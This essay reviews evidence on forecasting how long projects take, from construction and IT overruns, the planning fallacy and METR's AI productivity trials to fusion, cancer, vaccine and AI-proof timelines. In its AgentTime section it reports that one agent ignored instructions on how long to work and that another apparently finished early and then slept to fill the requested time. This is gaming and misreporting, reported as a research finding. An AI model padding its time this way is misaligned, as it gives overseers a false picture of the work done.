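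Critics of Flyvbjerg's work have mostly focused on his studies of large construction projects, and the main dispute is over which cost estimate to measure overruns against. Flyvbjerg uses the estimate from when the decision to build was made. The construction researchers Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui are among those who would use the contract price, which is set later and usually gives a smaller overrun. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied that researchers should use one consistent baseline and keep valid outliers in the data. The earlier baseline is better for judging a completion forecast because people had that estimate when they could still decide not to start. Anyone comparing studies, however, first has to check which baseline each one used.

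### Does uncertainty shrink as the work proceeds?

Many project managers expect their estimates to improve steadily as they learn more. The usual picture of this is the "cone of uncertainty", which the software engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981. In this picture, an estimate made at the start of a project may be four times too high or four times too low. The range narrows as the team settles the requirements and design, and closes when the software is complete.

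Boehm drew the cone from judgement, though it looks like a summary of data. In *The Cone of Uncertainty* (Leanpub), Laurent Bossavit reports finding a footnote in Boehm's book which states that the ranges were set "subjectively". Luiz Laranjeira nevertheless described them as empirically validated in a 1990 paper. Steve McConnell, whose 1996 book made the cone famous, then cited that paper as supporting research.

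*Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty* (Little, 2006) tested the idea that estimates become more accurate as a project proceeds. It used records of 106 projects at Landmark Graphics, a software company. On average, the work took about twice as long as first estimated, and the worst project overran by nearly 700 percent. The ratios of actual to estimated time followed a lognormal distribution, and the range of uncertainty stayed almost the same as projects progressed.

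McConnell (2018), in *Cone of Uncertainty*, describes the cone as the best case for reducing estimation error, and writes that skilled project leaders accept it and plan around it. *The Cone of Uncertainty*, from McConnell's company, Construx, says that on a short cycle of work the gap between high and low estimates can fall from a factor of 4 to a factor of 1.6 in a few days, once the team has completed the requirements and the user interface design. This is reasonable advice, since deciding what to build removes one source of error. But if the cone is a best case, Little's wide ranges can't contradict it, and it no longer predicts how accurate a given team's estimates will be.

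Part of the narrowing is arithmetic, because the upper edge of the cone closes even if the managers learn nothing. Shape of Code's *Multiple estimates for the same project* (2021) analyses 882 estimates from 121 completed Landmark projects. Nobody estimates that a project will take less time than it has already taken, so an estimate made halfway through a project's actual duration can be too low by a factor of two at most, and one made 80 percent of the way through by a factor of 1.25 at most.

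This fits with Little's result if the constant uncertainty is about the work that remains. Suppose a team is always liable to underestimate the remaining time by half. When it estimates twelve months, it may need twenty-four, and when it estimates one month, it may need two. The forecast completion date gets more accurate because less work is left, even though the team is no better at estimating.

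This arithmetic gives little reassurance about an open-ended problem, because "half done" in the Landmark data means half of the final duration, which the analyst knows only because the project has finished. A team whose task list is still growing can believe it is 90 percent done when it is 30 percent done, and its estimate of the total duration is then too low by a factor of three.

### Reference-class forecasting

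Estimates built up from a project's details tend to be too low. Reference-class forecasting ignores most of those details and corrects the estimate using the overrun ratios of similar finished projects. *Stochastic Data for Project Planning* (2024) credits the method to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. It gives the example of a new power plant, where the planner should at least find out what the last three power plants cost before adding up the cost of the parts.

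For example, suppose a firm budgets $1 million for an IT project and uses the 4,677 projects in the 2022 data as its reference class. The first two rows below come from counting projects, and the last two come from the power-law fit.

| Chance that the money will be enough | Money to set aside |
|---|---|
| 60% | $1 million |
| 89% | $2 million |
| 95% | $3.6 million |
| 99% | $12 million |

The firm can choose a row according to how badly an overrun would hurt it. It only needs to know how often other projects overran and by how much, not what will go wrong in its own.

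Jørgensen lists the use of relevant historical data among the well-documented ways to improve estimates, and reports that accuracy improves when estimators can find similar past projects. Vazquez (2023) provides some theoretical support in *Emerge of scaling in project schedules*, arguing mathematically that delays in construction projects follow a common family of curves. In this family, the chance of a delay no longer than z is exp(−(z_c/z)^(1/s)), so the forecaster only has to estimate the scale z_c and the shape s. Vazquez thinks the data suggest s = 1. With that shape, the chance of a delay longer than z falls roughly as 1/z when z is large, which makes the mean delay infinite. Even a perfect reference class would then give the forecaster percentiles but no usable average.

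A small reference class will often include no extreme overruns. If 10.6 percent of projects cost more than double what was planned, there is a 71 percent chance that none of the last three did, and a 33 percent chance that none of the last ten did. A manager who looks at only a few familiar projects may become more confident as a result.

People also resist the method by insisting that their project is unique. In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025) studied more than 1,300 IT projects and found no correlation between how unique a project seemed to its managers and how unique it was. But projects that seemed unique performed worse. Their managers may have ignored useful experience, or they may have noticed a real difficulty that the researchers' measure of uniqueness did not capture.

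Some projects lack a good reference class. Jørgensen lists very large, complicated software projects among the problems that nobody has a good method for estimating, partly because there is less relevant experience to draw on. Choosing a class also takes judgement. A forecaster could compare a new hospital records system with other hospital systems, other government IT projects or other projects of its size, and each class may give a different answer. Finished projects are a doubtful comparison for a problem that nobody has solved before, because they include only work that could be completed.

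### When the past is too slow a guide

Reference classes can also make forecasts too pessimistic. In the 2022 data, cost overruns showed no significant trend over 13 years, and Jørgensen found little change in accuracy over three decades. A forecaster in 2025 could reasonably have assumed that software work would keep taking about as long as before. In 2026, AI agents completed at least some rewrites of existing programs much faster than that assumption implied.

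The port of Bun took 11 days, against Sumner's estimate of a year for a small human team, a ratio of about 0.03. GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer, backed by a team, led most of the work and that the AI bill was about $120,000. The engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two, a ratio of between 0.15 and 0.3.

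The estimates were for human teams, so these are not overrun ratios in the usual sense. Engineers are also more likely to write about successful rewrites than abandoned ones. But the gaps are too large to dismiss as ordinary estimating error.

Both teams also had a working program to copy, so they could skip the slow work of finding out what users wanted. The speed of a rewrite is therefore weak evidence of how quickly AI agents could finish a project whose requirements nobody has worked out yet. It does mean forecasters should ask how much of a new job is well specified before applying overruns from 2002 to 2014 to all of it.

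## Experiments on people and AI systems estimating their own work

A company's records rarely show why its estimates were wrong. The estimators may have been biased, in which case they could correct their next forecast, or the outcome may have depended on things nobody could have known at the start. Experiments help separate these explanations because a researcher can give many people similar tasks, vary what they think about before forecasting, and see whether their forecasts improve.

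The average squared error of a set of forecasts equals the square of the average error (the bias) plus the variance of the errors around that average (the scatter). If everyone finishes ten days late, adding ten days to each forecast makes them all exact, but if half finish ten days late and half ten days early, the bias is already zero and no fixed adjustment helps. Someone with better information might still have predicted who would be late, so scatter does not prove that the completion times were unpredictable.

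### The planning fallacy

The planning fallacy is believing that one's own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects ran late. Kahneman and Amos Tversky described it in 1979. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) tested it on 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis. An interviewer telephoned each student and asked when they would submit it, and for a best-case and a worst-case date.

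The 33 students who submitted before the records closed had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, about 1.6 times as long. Only 29.7 percent of the whole group finished by their best-estimate date, and just over half missed even their worst-case date.

Students who predicted later dates still tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. The worst-case dates were much less biased than the best estimates, but they were no more accurate for individual students, missing by 23.2 days on average compared with 22.6 for the best estimates.

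In a second study, Buehler and colleagues tested whether students made optimistic predictions only to look diligent. The researchers told some participants that they would check the predictions for accuracy, and this made no difference. Students expected to finish schoolwork in 5.8 days and took 10.7. They expected to finish other jobs, such as fixing a bicycle, in 5.0 days and took 9.2. They were 74 percent sure, on average, that they would finish the schoolwork on time, but only 37 percent did.

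In a third study, students thought aloud while predicting. About 71 percent of their thoughts were plans for doing the work, 3 percent were about what might go wrong, and 7 percent were about past projects. This suggests that making people think about the past might help. Buehler and colleagues tried it on 123 students who had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour.

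| What students did before predicting | Predicted days | Actual days | Average miss in either direction (days) | Finished on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
| Recalled similar assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Recalled them and linked them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60% |

Remembering past assignments did not remove the bias. The third group also had to work out when they would finish if they left this assignment as late as usual, and describe a plausible way that could happen. This removed the bias but left the average error unchanged, because these students were now too pessimistic about as often as too optimistic. The correction would help a teacher planning for the whole class, but would do little for a student who wanted to know their own finishing date.

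The bias also depends on who is forecasting. In a fifth study, observers who predicted when somebody else would finish gave dates that were too late and relied more on that person's past record.

Later research supports the basic finding better than it supports the remedies. *Backward planning*, a study of whether people predict better by planning back from the goal, cites research that found that people underestimate how long personal, academic and work tasks take. These studies extend the thesis study's result to new tasks but are not exact replications. In 2004, Sanna and Schwarz reported that students became more realistic after listing reasons they might do poorly in an exam. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, could not reproduce that effect. Their result comes from a single conference poster, but it is a reason not to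 assume that a short exercise will fix a forecast.

### Anchors and ranges in software estimates

Uninformative numbers also influence professional estimators, an effect called anchoring. Jorge Aranda and Steve Easterbrook demonstrated this in 2005 by asking people to estimate how long a software project would take after reading a guess from a manager who admitted to having no relevant experience. People who read a guess of 20 months gave much longer estimates than those who read a guess of two months.

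The effect seems to be weaker outside the laboratory. Jørgensen and Stein Grimstad paid 46 outsourcing companies to estimate the same five projects, and gave some of the companies misleading details, such as a client's unrealistic hope of a low cost. In 2011 they reported much smaller effects than laboratory studies had found. Companies that regularly estimate projects may rely more on their own records or take more care.

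Software professionals also give effort ranges that are too narrow. Jørgensen, Karl Halvor Teigen and Kjetil Moløkken reported in 2004 that ranges given for real projects contained the actual effort far less often than the stated confidence, such as 90 percent, implied. The logarithmic score penalizes this overconfidence heavily. Someone who says 90 percent every time and is right 60 percent of the time scores −0.98 on average, worse than the −0.69 they would get by always saying 50 percent. Jørgensen advises setting the range from the errors on earlier projects, which corrects the width without requiring the estimator to feel less sure.

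### METR's trials of developers using AI tools

In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial that measured both how long programming tasks took and how long programmers expected them to take (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

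The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, but it increased their time by 19 percent, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. Economists and machine-learning experts were further off. The economists forecast a 39 percent reduction, and the machine-learning experts forecast 38 percent.

After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had cut their working time by 20 percent. One reason may be that developers never see how long a task done with AI would have taken without it. Yet their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fairly good idea of which tasks would be long even though they misjudged the effect of AI.

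The slowdown result is now dated. It applied to early-2025 tools, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and to large projects that the developers already knew well. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial that began in August 2025 with newer tools. For ten developers from the first trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18 percent, with an interval from a 38 percent cut to a 9 percent increase. For 47 new developers, the estimate was a 4 percent cut, with an interval from a 15 percent cut to a 9 percent increase.

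METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The missing tasks are therefore likely those on which AI helps most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's re-analysis, estimates the speed-up at 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If these estimates are correct, the developers had some idea of where AI would help.

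Surveys produce much higher numbers. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI between February and April, and the median respondent said it made them three times as fast. When asked about the value of their work, they gave median increases of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's staff, who know about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

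In November 2026, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* used a design that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. Researchers randomly assigned people one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. People using the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This is good evidence that Fable 5 helped more on that task. But the study didn't measure the speed-up over working without AI, so it can't show whether people's beliefs about that speed-up have become more accurate.

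### AI agents forecasting their own work

AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, tend to overestimate how long their work will take. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents to forecast their running time on 222 tasks, including coding, office work and research. They then ran the agents on the same tasks with no time limit and compared the forecasts with the actual times.

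| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Average forecast ÷ actual time | Typical miss in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | About 3 | 3.8 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 1.4 | 2.9 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 1.3 | 2.6 times |

The averages are geometric means, so a forecast of double the actual time and one of half cancel out. Dividing Fable's forecasts by 1.3 and Astra's by 1.4 would remove their bias, but the typical miss for each would still be a factor of about two or more. Most of Sol's error could come from its bias, so a similar correction might help it much more. Some of the remaining scatter may be variation between runs, which Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did not measure.

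*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) had earlier found that models from four families overestimated how long they would take by a factor of four to seven. They predicted minutes, as a person might need, for tasks they finished in seconds. The models may have learned how long work takes people but not how fast they work themselves. The newer agents seem to distinguish somewhat between human speed and their own. In a preliminary test for *AgentTime*, Fable 5 estimated that a skilled human would need about four times as long as it would.

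AI agents overestimate both how long their work will take and how likely it is to succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models from late 2025 the same 100 programming tasks. A separate copy of each model estimated the chance of success, once before the work and once after inspecting the finished code.

| Agent | Predicted success before | Predicted success after | Actual success |
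|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 61% | 27% |

Seeing the finished code did not noticeably improve the models' estimates. In a randomly chosen pair of one success and one failure, the success had the higher estimate 51 to 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Estimates made before the work did slightly better, at 53 to 64 percent, though the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the model from how hard the task is.

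The average overconfidence was easy to remove, at least for GPT. Kaddour and colleagues fitted a curve that converts its stated probabilities into realistic ones, which reduced the average gap between stated and actual success rates from 42 percentage points to 1. But the curve doesn't change how the tasks rank by confidence, so GPT was no better at telling which of its solutions would fail. Adding a few days to every prediction, as the student learned to do, has much the same limitation.

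Other studies found varying degrees of overconfidence. *Blind Spots* (2026) compares models on two sets of command-line tasks. Before starting, the large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident, although most could predict their successes better than chance. Only some became more realistic after failing.

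Some of the scatter in these forecasts may also be removable. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, 2026) predicted small models' success more accurately from the models' internal activity than from measures based on their output. If larger models are similar, they have information about their chances of success that their stated confidence doesn't reflect.

### From short tasks to open-ended work

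People can correct a bias only after measuring it, which requires repeated outcomes. The students had years of past assignments, and Kaddour and colleagues had 100 scored tasks. Forecasters of long research programmes seldom have such a record, and they can't use a correction from these experiments, because students underestimated their own times while observers and AI agents overestimated. The experiments make it plausible that a long-range forecaster is biased, but they don't establish the size of the bias or always its direction.

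Forecasts that assume AI will speed up the work have a separate problem. In METR's first trial, developers used AI tools for many hours and still thought the tools had sped up their work, when the tools had slowed it down. Since then, it has become harder to find people willing to work without AI for comparison, so forecasters may have to rely on the kind of belief that the trial found to be mistaken.

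Nearly all of these tasks also had a definite end, such as a submitted thesis, an accepted code change or a passed test. *AgentTime* includes some that do not, such as improving a program that can always be made better. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told Fable 5.1 how long to work, it mostly ignored the instruction on ordinary tasks and stopped when it had finished. Their figures imply that when told to work 16 times as long, it worked only about 1.6 times as long on those tasks, but about 8.5 times as long on the open-ended ones. When they asked it to work for 10, 40 and 150 minutes on one optimisation problem, it stopped after 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes.

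Open-ended work has no rule for when to stop, and a time limit is a poor substitute because an agent can use up the time without making progress. GPT-6 Astra was the best of the three models at working for the requested time. But when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko checked 49 of its multi-step runs that had ended on time, they found 14 in which it appeared to finish early and then slept until the time was up.

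## Forecasts for research programmes: fusion, medicine and mathematics

A research programme that lasts decades happens only once, so nobody can rerun it with a different estimator, as psychologists did with student assignments. The available evidence is a record of dated forecasts and later events. The people who gave the dates also usually controlled neither the budget nor the definition of success, a complication the experiments left out.

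### Fusion power

A fusion power plant would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. Its operators would have to heat the fuel into a plasma, a gas of charged particles, at about 100 million degrees and hold it together long enough to get more energy out than they put in.

American planners in the 1970s were more careful about forecasting fusion power than the old joke that it is 30 years away and always will be would suggest. The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) gave several possible dates for a demonstration plant, each tied to a level of funding.

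| Funding level | Demonstration plant |
|---|---|
| Basic research only | Possibly never |
| Moderate growth | Early 21st century |
| Aggressive | Late 1990s |
| Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s |
| Maximum effective effort | About 1990 |

The planners worked out the aggressive case in detail. It had a plant running in 1998 and a total development cost of roughly $15 billion in 1978 dollars. They added that the date also depended on technical results and on how much risk the programme accepted at each step.

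*Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) describes what happened next. Congress wrote the plan into law in 1980 as a 20-year, $20 billion effort, but the energy crisis was ending, nobody carried out the law, and budgets fell. Around 1990 a government panel recommended a new target of 2025, assuming that annual funding would reach $620 million by 1996. Congress provided $244 million that year and told the Department of Energy to stop organising fusion research around a schedule, and the plan that followed had no target date.

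Dean blames a lack of funding, and he has a stake in the answer because he chaired the committee that drew up the 1976 plan. But the plan's forecast did depend on funding that Congress didn't provide. The lack of a plant in 1998 therefore doesn't show that the planners misjudged the physics, though there is no evidence that they got it right either.

Funded projects have also run late. In 2004 Dean wrote that the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory then under construction in California, aimed to ignite a pellet of fusion fuel around 2010. In December 2022 it first got more energy from a pellet than its lasers had delivered, about eighteen years after Dean wrote instead of the expected six.

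ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that China, Europe, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and the US are building in France. According to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*, its first plasma was scheduled for 2016, then postponed to 2019, then 2020, then 2025. In 2024 the managers dropped that milestone and announced that research would start in 2034. The official start was five years away at the beginning of 2011 and ten years away in 2024.

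The 2034 ITER machine will be more complete than the one planned for 2025, which would have produced only a brief test plasma. ITER (2024) compared the two schedules milestone by milestone.

| Milestone | 2016 schedule | 2024 schedule | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025 | 2034 | 9 years |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 | 3 years |
| Fusion with deuterium only | About 2035 | 2035 | Almost none |
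| Fusion with deuterium and tritium | 2035 | 2039 | 4 years |

ITER's schedule has slipped by either nine years or four, depending on the milestone used. The deuterium–tritium date is more useful to track because the machine is being built to run that reaction and the milestone's definition hasn't changed, though both the earlier and revised dates are forecasts.

ITER's director general, Pietro Barabaschi, attributed the delay partly to the pandemic and to faults such as cracked cooling pipes. He also admitted that the planning had been "too optimistic", according to Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*. The new schedule has held up so far. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that in July 2026 workers installed the sixth of the reactor vessel's nine sections almost six months early. This is encouraging for assembly, but it is little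 evidence of how the years of testing that follow will go.

The Brussels Times' *EU unveils fusion energy roadmap* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the European Commission published a fusion strategy with a roadmap towards commercialisation by 2034, the year ITER is due to start research. The two dates are compatible because the strategy also covers other reactor designs, but "towards commercialisation" is too vague for anyone to judge in 2034 whether the goal has been met.

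### Cancer and the AIDS vaccine

The American campaign against cancer never had an agreed definition of completion, although some of its supporters set deadlines for it. In December 1969 a group founded by the lobbyist Mary Lasker ran a full-page newspaper advertisement headlined "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer", according to KFF Health News' *The War on Cancer at 50*. *H. Res. 1087* (1970), a resolution in the House of Representatives, called for a national commitment to cure and control the disease "within this decade". President Richard Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971. The act's most optimistic supporters promised a cure by the country's bicentennial in 1976, according to The Cancer Letter's *A document in perspective* (2021).

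In his main statement on the cancer programme, *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program* (1971), Nixon gave no date, called biomedical research "notoriously unpredictable" and asked for patience during a wait of unknown length. Some later accounts, such as History News Network's *The "War on Cancer" at 50* (2021), still attribute the 1976 promise to him. People may have remembered instead that he compared the task to splitting the atom and reaching the Moon.

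Rettig (1977), in *Cancer Crusade*, writes that the National Institutes of Health and most biomedical researchers opposed the Act, and that researchers knew how slowly and uncertainly laboratory results turn into treatments. The bicentennial deadline came from people who were trying to get a law passed, so it is poor evidence about how well experts forecast.

Whether the programme seems to have worked depends on when it is judged. Jemal, Ward and Thun (2010), in *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer*, found that the age-adjusted cancer death rate for American men rose from 249 per 100,000 in 1970 to 280 in 1990, then fell to 221 by 2006. Women's rates followed a similar course. In 1990, the programme would have looked like a failure. *The role of aging in cancer* puts the total fall between 1971 and 2019 at 27 percent, which represents many lives saved but is far from a cure.

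In 1986 the National Cancer Institute set the checkable goal of halving the cancer death rate by 2000. Friedman (2009), in *The Promise of Comprehensive Cancer Control*, reports that by the mid-1990s it was clear that this would not happen.

Officials could also report numbers that were easier to improve. In 1975 the institute's director pointed to tumours found early and to patients alive five years after diagnosis. Otis Brawley, an oncologist who annotated that report for The Cancer Letter, notes that people often misuse survival figures to claim progress. If a scan finds a tumour two years sooner and the patient still dies on the same day, survival after diagnosis is two years longer even though the patient lived no longer. Some of the early finds weren't cancer. A pathologist later reviewed 506 very small lesions from the institute's breast screening programme and found no cancer in 66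 of them, but almost all of the women with those 66 lesions had already had treatment, usually a radical mastectomy.

In 1984 Margaret Heckler, then the US health secretary, hoped to have an AIDS vaccine "ready for testing in about two years", according to the full text that McGinnis (1984), an official in her department, sent to colleagues. People often exaggerate this forecast too, describing it as a promise of a vaccine within two years. The first American trial opened in August 1987, after about three years and four months. Heckler also hoped that a blood test would be widely available in six months, and regulators approved one after about ten. Both forecasts had an overrun ratio of about 1.7, similar to those of the thesis students.

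Nobody could predict when testing would produce a working HIV vaccine. A trial in Thailand reported 31 percent fewer infections in 2009, but a later trial of a similar vaccine in South Africa found no protection. In *Developing an HIV vaccine, one small step at a time*, de Miguel reports that no HIV vaccine has yet been shown to protect people in large trials. Researchers are now trying to produce antibodies that recognise the virus's many variants. Gray (2026) expects the next trial of whether a vaccine works to be at least five years away, and notes that good preventive drugs have made such trials harder to design.

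COVID-19 vaccines arrived earlier than forecast. In March 2020 Anthony Fauci, the leading US infectious disease official, said that a vaccine would take at least a year to 18 months. British regulators authorised one that December. Researchers had already developed the basic technology and studied related coronaviruses. Most people's immune systems can also clear the virus without help, which is not true of HIV, and in 1984 nobody knew how much that difference would matter.

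### Apollo and the Human Genome Project

In May 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a person on the Moon and returning them safely before the end of the decade. Astronauts landed in July 1969. Cancer campaigners used Apollo as their model, but the cancer researcher Craig Thompson says in Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?* that the comparison fails, because NASA had all the physics it needed when it planned the missions, whereas cancer researchers still lack some of the basic science.

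Known physics can't fully explain the difference between Apollo and fusion, because many of ITER's delays came from manufacturing and assembly. Apollo also had money that the fusion planners never got. At its peak in the mid-1960s, NASA received more than 4 percent of federal spending. Apollo's goal was also narrow, since Kennedy didn't promise a lunar base or cheap space travel, either of which would have kept NASA busy for decades.

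The Human Genome Project finished early by its own definition. Its leaders began in 1990 with a plan to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA in 15 years, and they declared the work complete in April 2003. By "complete" they meant about 99 percent of the regions that contain genes, with no more than one error in 10,000 letters. The sequence left out about 8 percent of the whole genome, mostly long repetitive stretches that the methods of the time couldn't piece together.

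The Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium published the first gapless human genome in 2022. It came from cells with no Y chromosome, and the group completed the Y chromosome's sequence in 2023. The Human Genome Project's overrun ratio is 0.87 if it ended in 2003 and 2.1 if it ended in 2022.

The narrower definition was sensible, because most researchers wanted the genes and could start using them almost twenty years sooner. But the leaders met their deadline partly by excluding work that nobody yet knew how to do. Whether the project is an example of good forecasting therefore depends on which definition of completion is used.

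### How long conjectures stay open

Mathematicians can't change what counts as finished in this way, because only a proof or a disproof settles a conjecture. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists conjectures that took widely varying times to prove: eight years for the Adams conjecture, 24 for the Weil conjectures and 78 for the Heawood conjecture.

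In 2010 Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland forecast when P versus NP would be solved, based on how long 18 other problems had taken to solve. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. They gave it about a 50 percent chance of being solved by 2024. Readers of *New Scientist*, which published the forecast, objected that the sample left out problems that were still unsolved.

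Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, of which 60 had been settled and 84 were open. The simplest model that fitted the data gave each conjecture a constant 1 percent chance of being solved each year, which implies an average wait of 100 years. From this model they calculated a 41 percent chance that somebody would solve P versus NP by 2024.

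The 41 percent figure looks too high even under their own model. At 1 percent a year, it is the chance of solving the problem within the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the question, to 2024. But the problem was still open in 2012, and the same rate gives only an 11 percent chance over the remaining twelve years. Hisano and Sornette say that they also allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians, but growth of 2 percent a year, the rate they use elsewhere, would raise the figure only to about 13 percent. P versus NP was still open in December 2026.

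Hisano and Sornette acknowledge weaknesses in their data. Mathematicians pose more conjectures every year, so most of those on the list are too young to have taken two centuries to settle. Conjectures settled within a few years seldom become famous enough to be listed, which makes the average wait look longer than it is. Several other distributions also fit the data about as well as the constant-rate model. The lognormal version has almost the same median wait, 67 years compared with 69, but for a conjecture that has already been open for 200 years, it implies an expected further wait of about 270 years instead of 100.

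### The proofs of 2026

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Live Science* reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic puzzles. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Romero reported followed in November.

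Experts had expected this kind of result much later. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares two surveys of AI researchers that used the same questions. In 2016 the median researcher gave AI an even chance of proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal by 2066. In 2022 the median date was 2037. AI systems passed that standard easily in 2026, 40 years before the first date and 11 years before the second.

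The same researchers' shorter-range forecasts had looked good. By 2023, Alexander could judge twelve of the 2016 survey's milestones, and the forecasts had been too early on six and too late on six. The 2022 survey's forecasts did badly, with nine milestones coming sooner than the median dates, some of them before the survey was held, and none coming later. Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds suitable for a hard problem and give it whenever someone asks. In the six years between the surveys, the forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later, half as far as it would have moved if respondents had repeated the same number of years.

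The wording of the question also affected the answers. In 2016, researchers' median forecast was 2061 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2138 for machines that could do the same for every occupation. The two events are nearly the same, but the medians are 77 years apart, so the forecasts contain little information about dates.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was a surprise of another kind, because most computer scientists had expected the hypothesis to be true. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The hypothesis held that the time required must grow exponentially with n. Any date a forecaster gave in 2025 for its proof would have been wrong. A better question would have been when the hypothesis would be settled,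 with separate probabilities for proof and refutation.

Even in mathematics, someone has to define what counts as a solution. The official description of the Navier–Stokes prize problem, published in 2000, accepts a breakdown under a smooth outside force, so OpenAI's result met the criteria. Many mathematicians cared more about whether a fluid can break down with no force acting on it. On November 20, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that it can, as Terence Tao described on his blog. The two results came ten weeks apart, a tiny gap compared with the decades that people had worked on the problem.

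Two complexity theorists have made opposing forecasts about P versus NP. Scott Aaronson wrote on November 25, 2026, that he feels for the first time that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". Lance Fortnow sees no good approach and in December repeated an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine". They agree on the likely answer and on what would count as a proof, so they disagree only about the path to one. Fortnow's prediction has a deadline of sorts, his own lifetime, but Aaronson's gives no date, so decades could pass without proving it wrong.

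Aaronson and Fortnow had just seen the same results. Aaronson extrapolates from how quickly AI has been settling problems. Fortnow's position fits the older view that progress on nearby problems is weak evidence about a proof whose main idea is still missing. The year's results favour Aaronson somewhat, since several of them settled problems that people had also thought out of reach. But this counts only AI's successes, and a fair test would include all the famous problems it tried and failed to solve.

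It would also be a mistake to apply the 2026 pace of progress in mathematics to fusion or vaccines without adjustment. A computer can check a formal proof in minutes or hours, so thousands of agents can try ideas and quickly find out which work. A vaccine trial has to wait for people to be exposed to a virus. AI may suggest better candidates, but it can't shorten that wait by the same factor as it speeds up the search for proofs.

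### Famous failures and scored forecasts

Most of the cases above are famous, and a forecast is more likely to become famous if it fails badly. In 1967 the World Health Organization began a ten-year campaign to eradicate smallpox, and the last natural case occurred in October 1977, less than a year after the deadline, but few people cite this as a forecast. In 1988 the organisation set out to eradicate polio by 2000, and the wild virus was still spreading in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025. Either campaign alone would give a very wrong idea of how such campaigns go.

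Selection can also favour optimists. In a 2016 review of AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, Muehlhauser cites concerns that people who expect quick progress are more likely to enter a field and that predictions of short timelines are more likely to be published. Published forecasts may therefore be more optimistic than the experts as a group.

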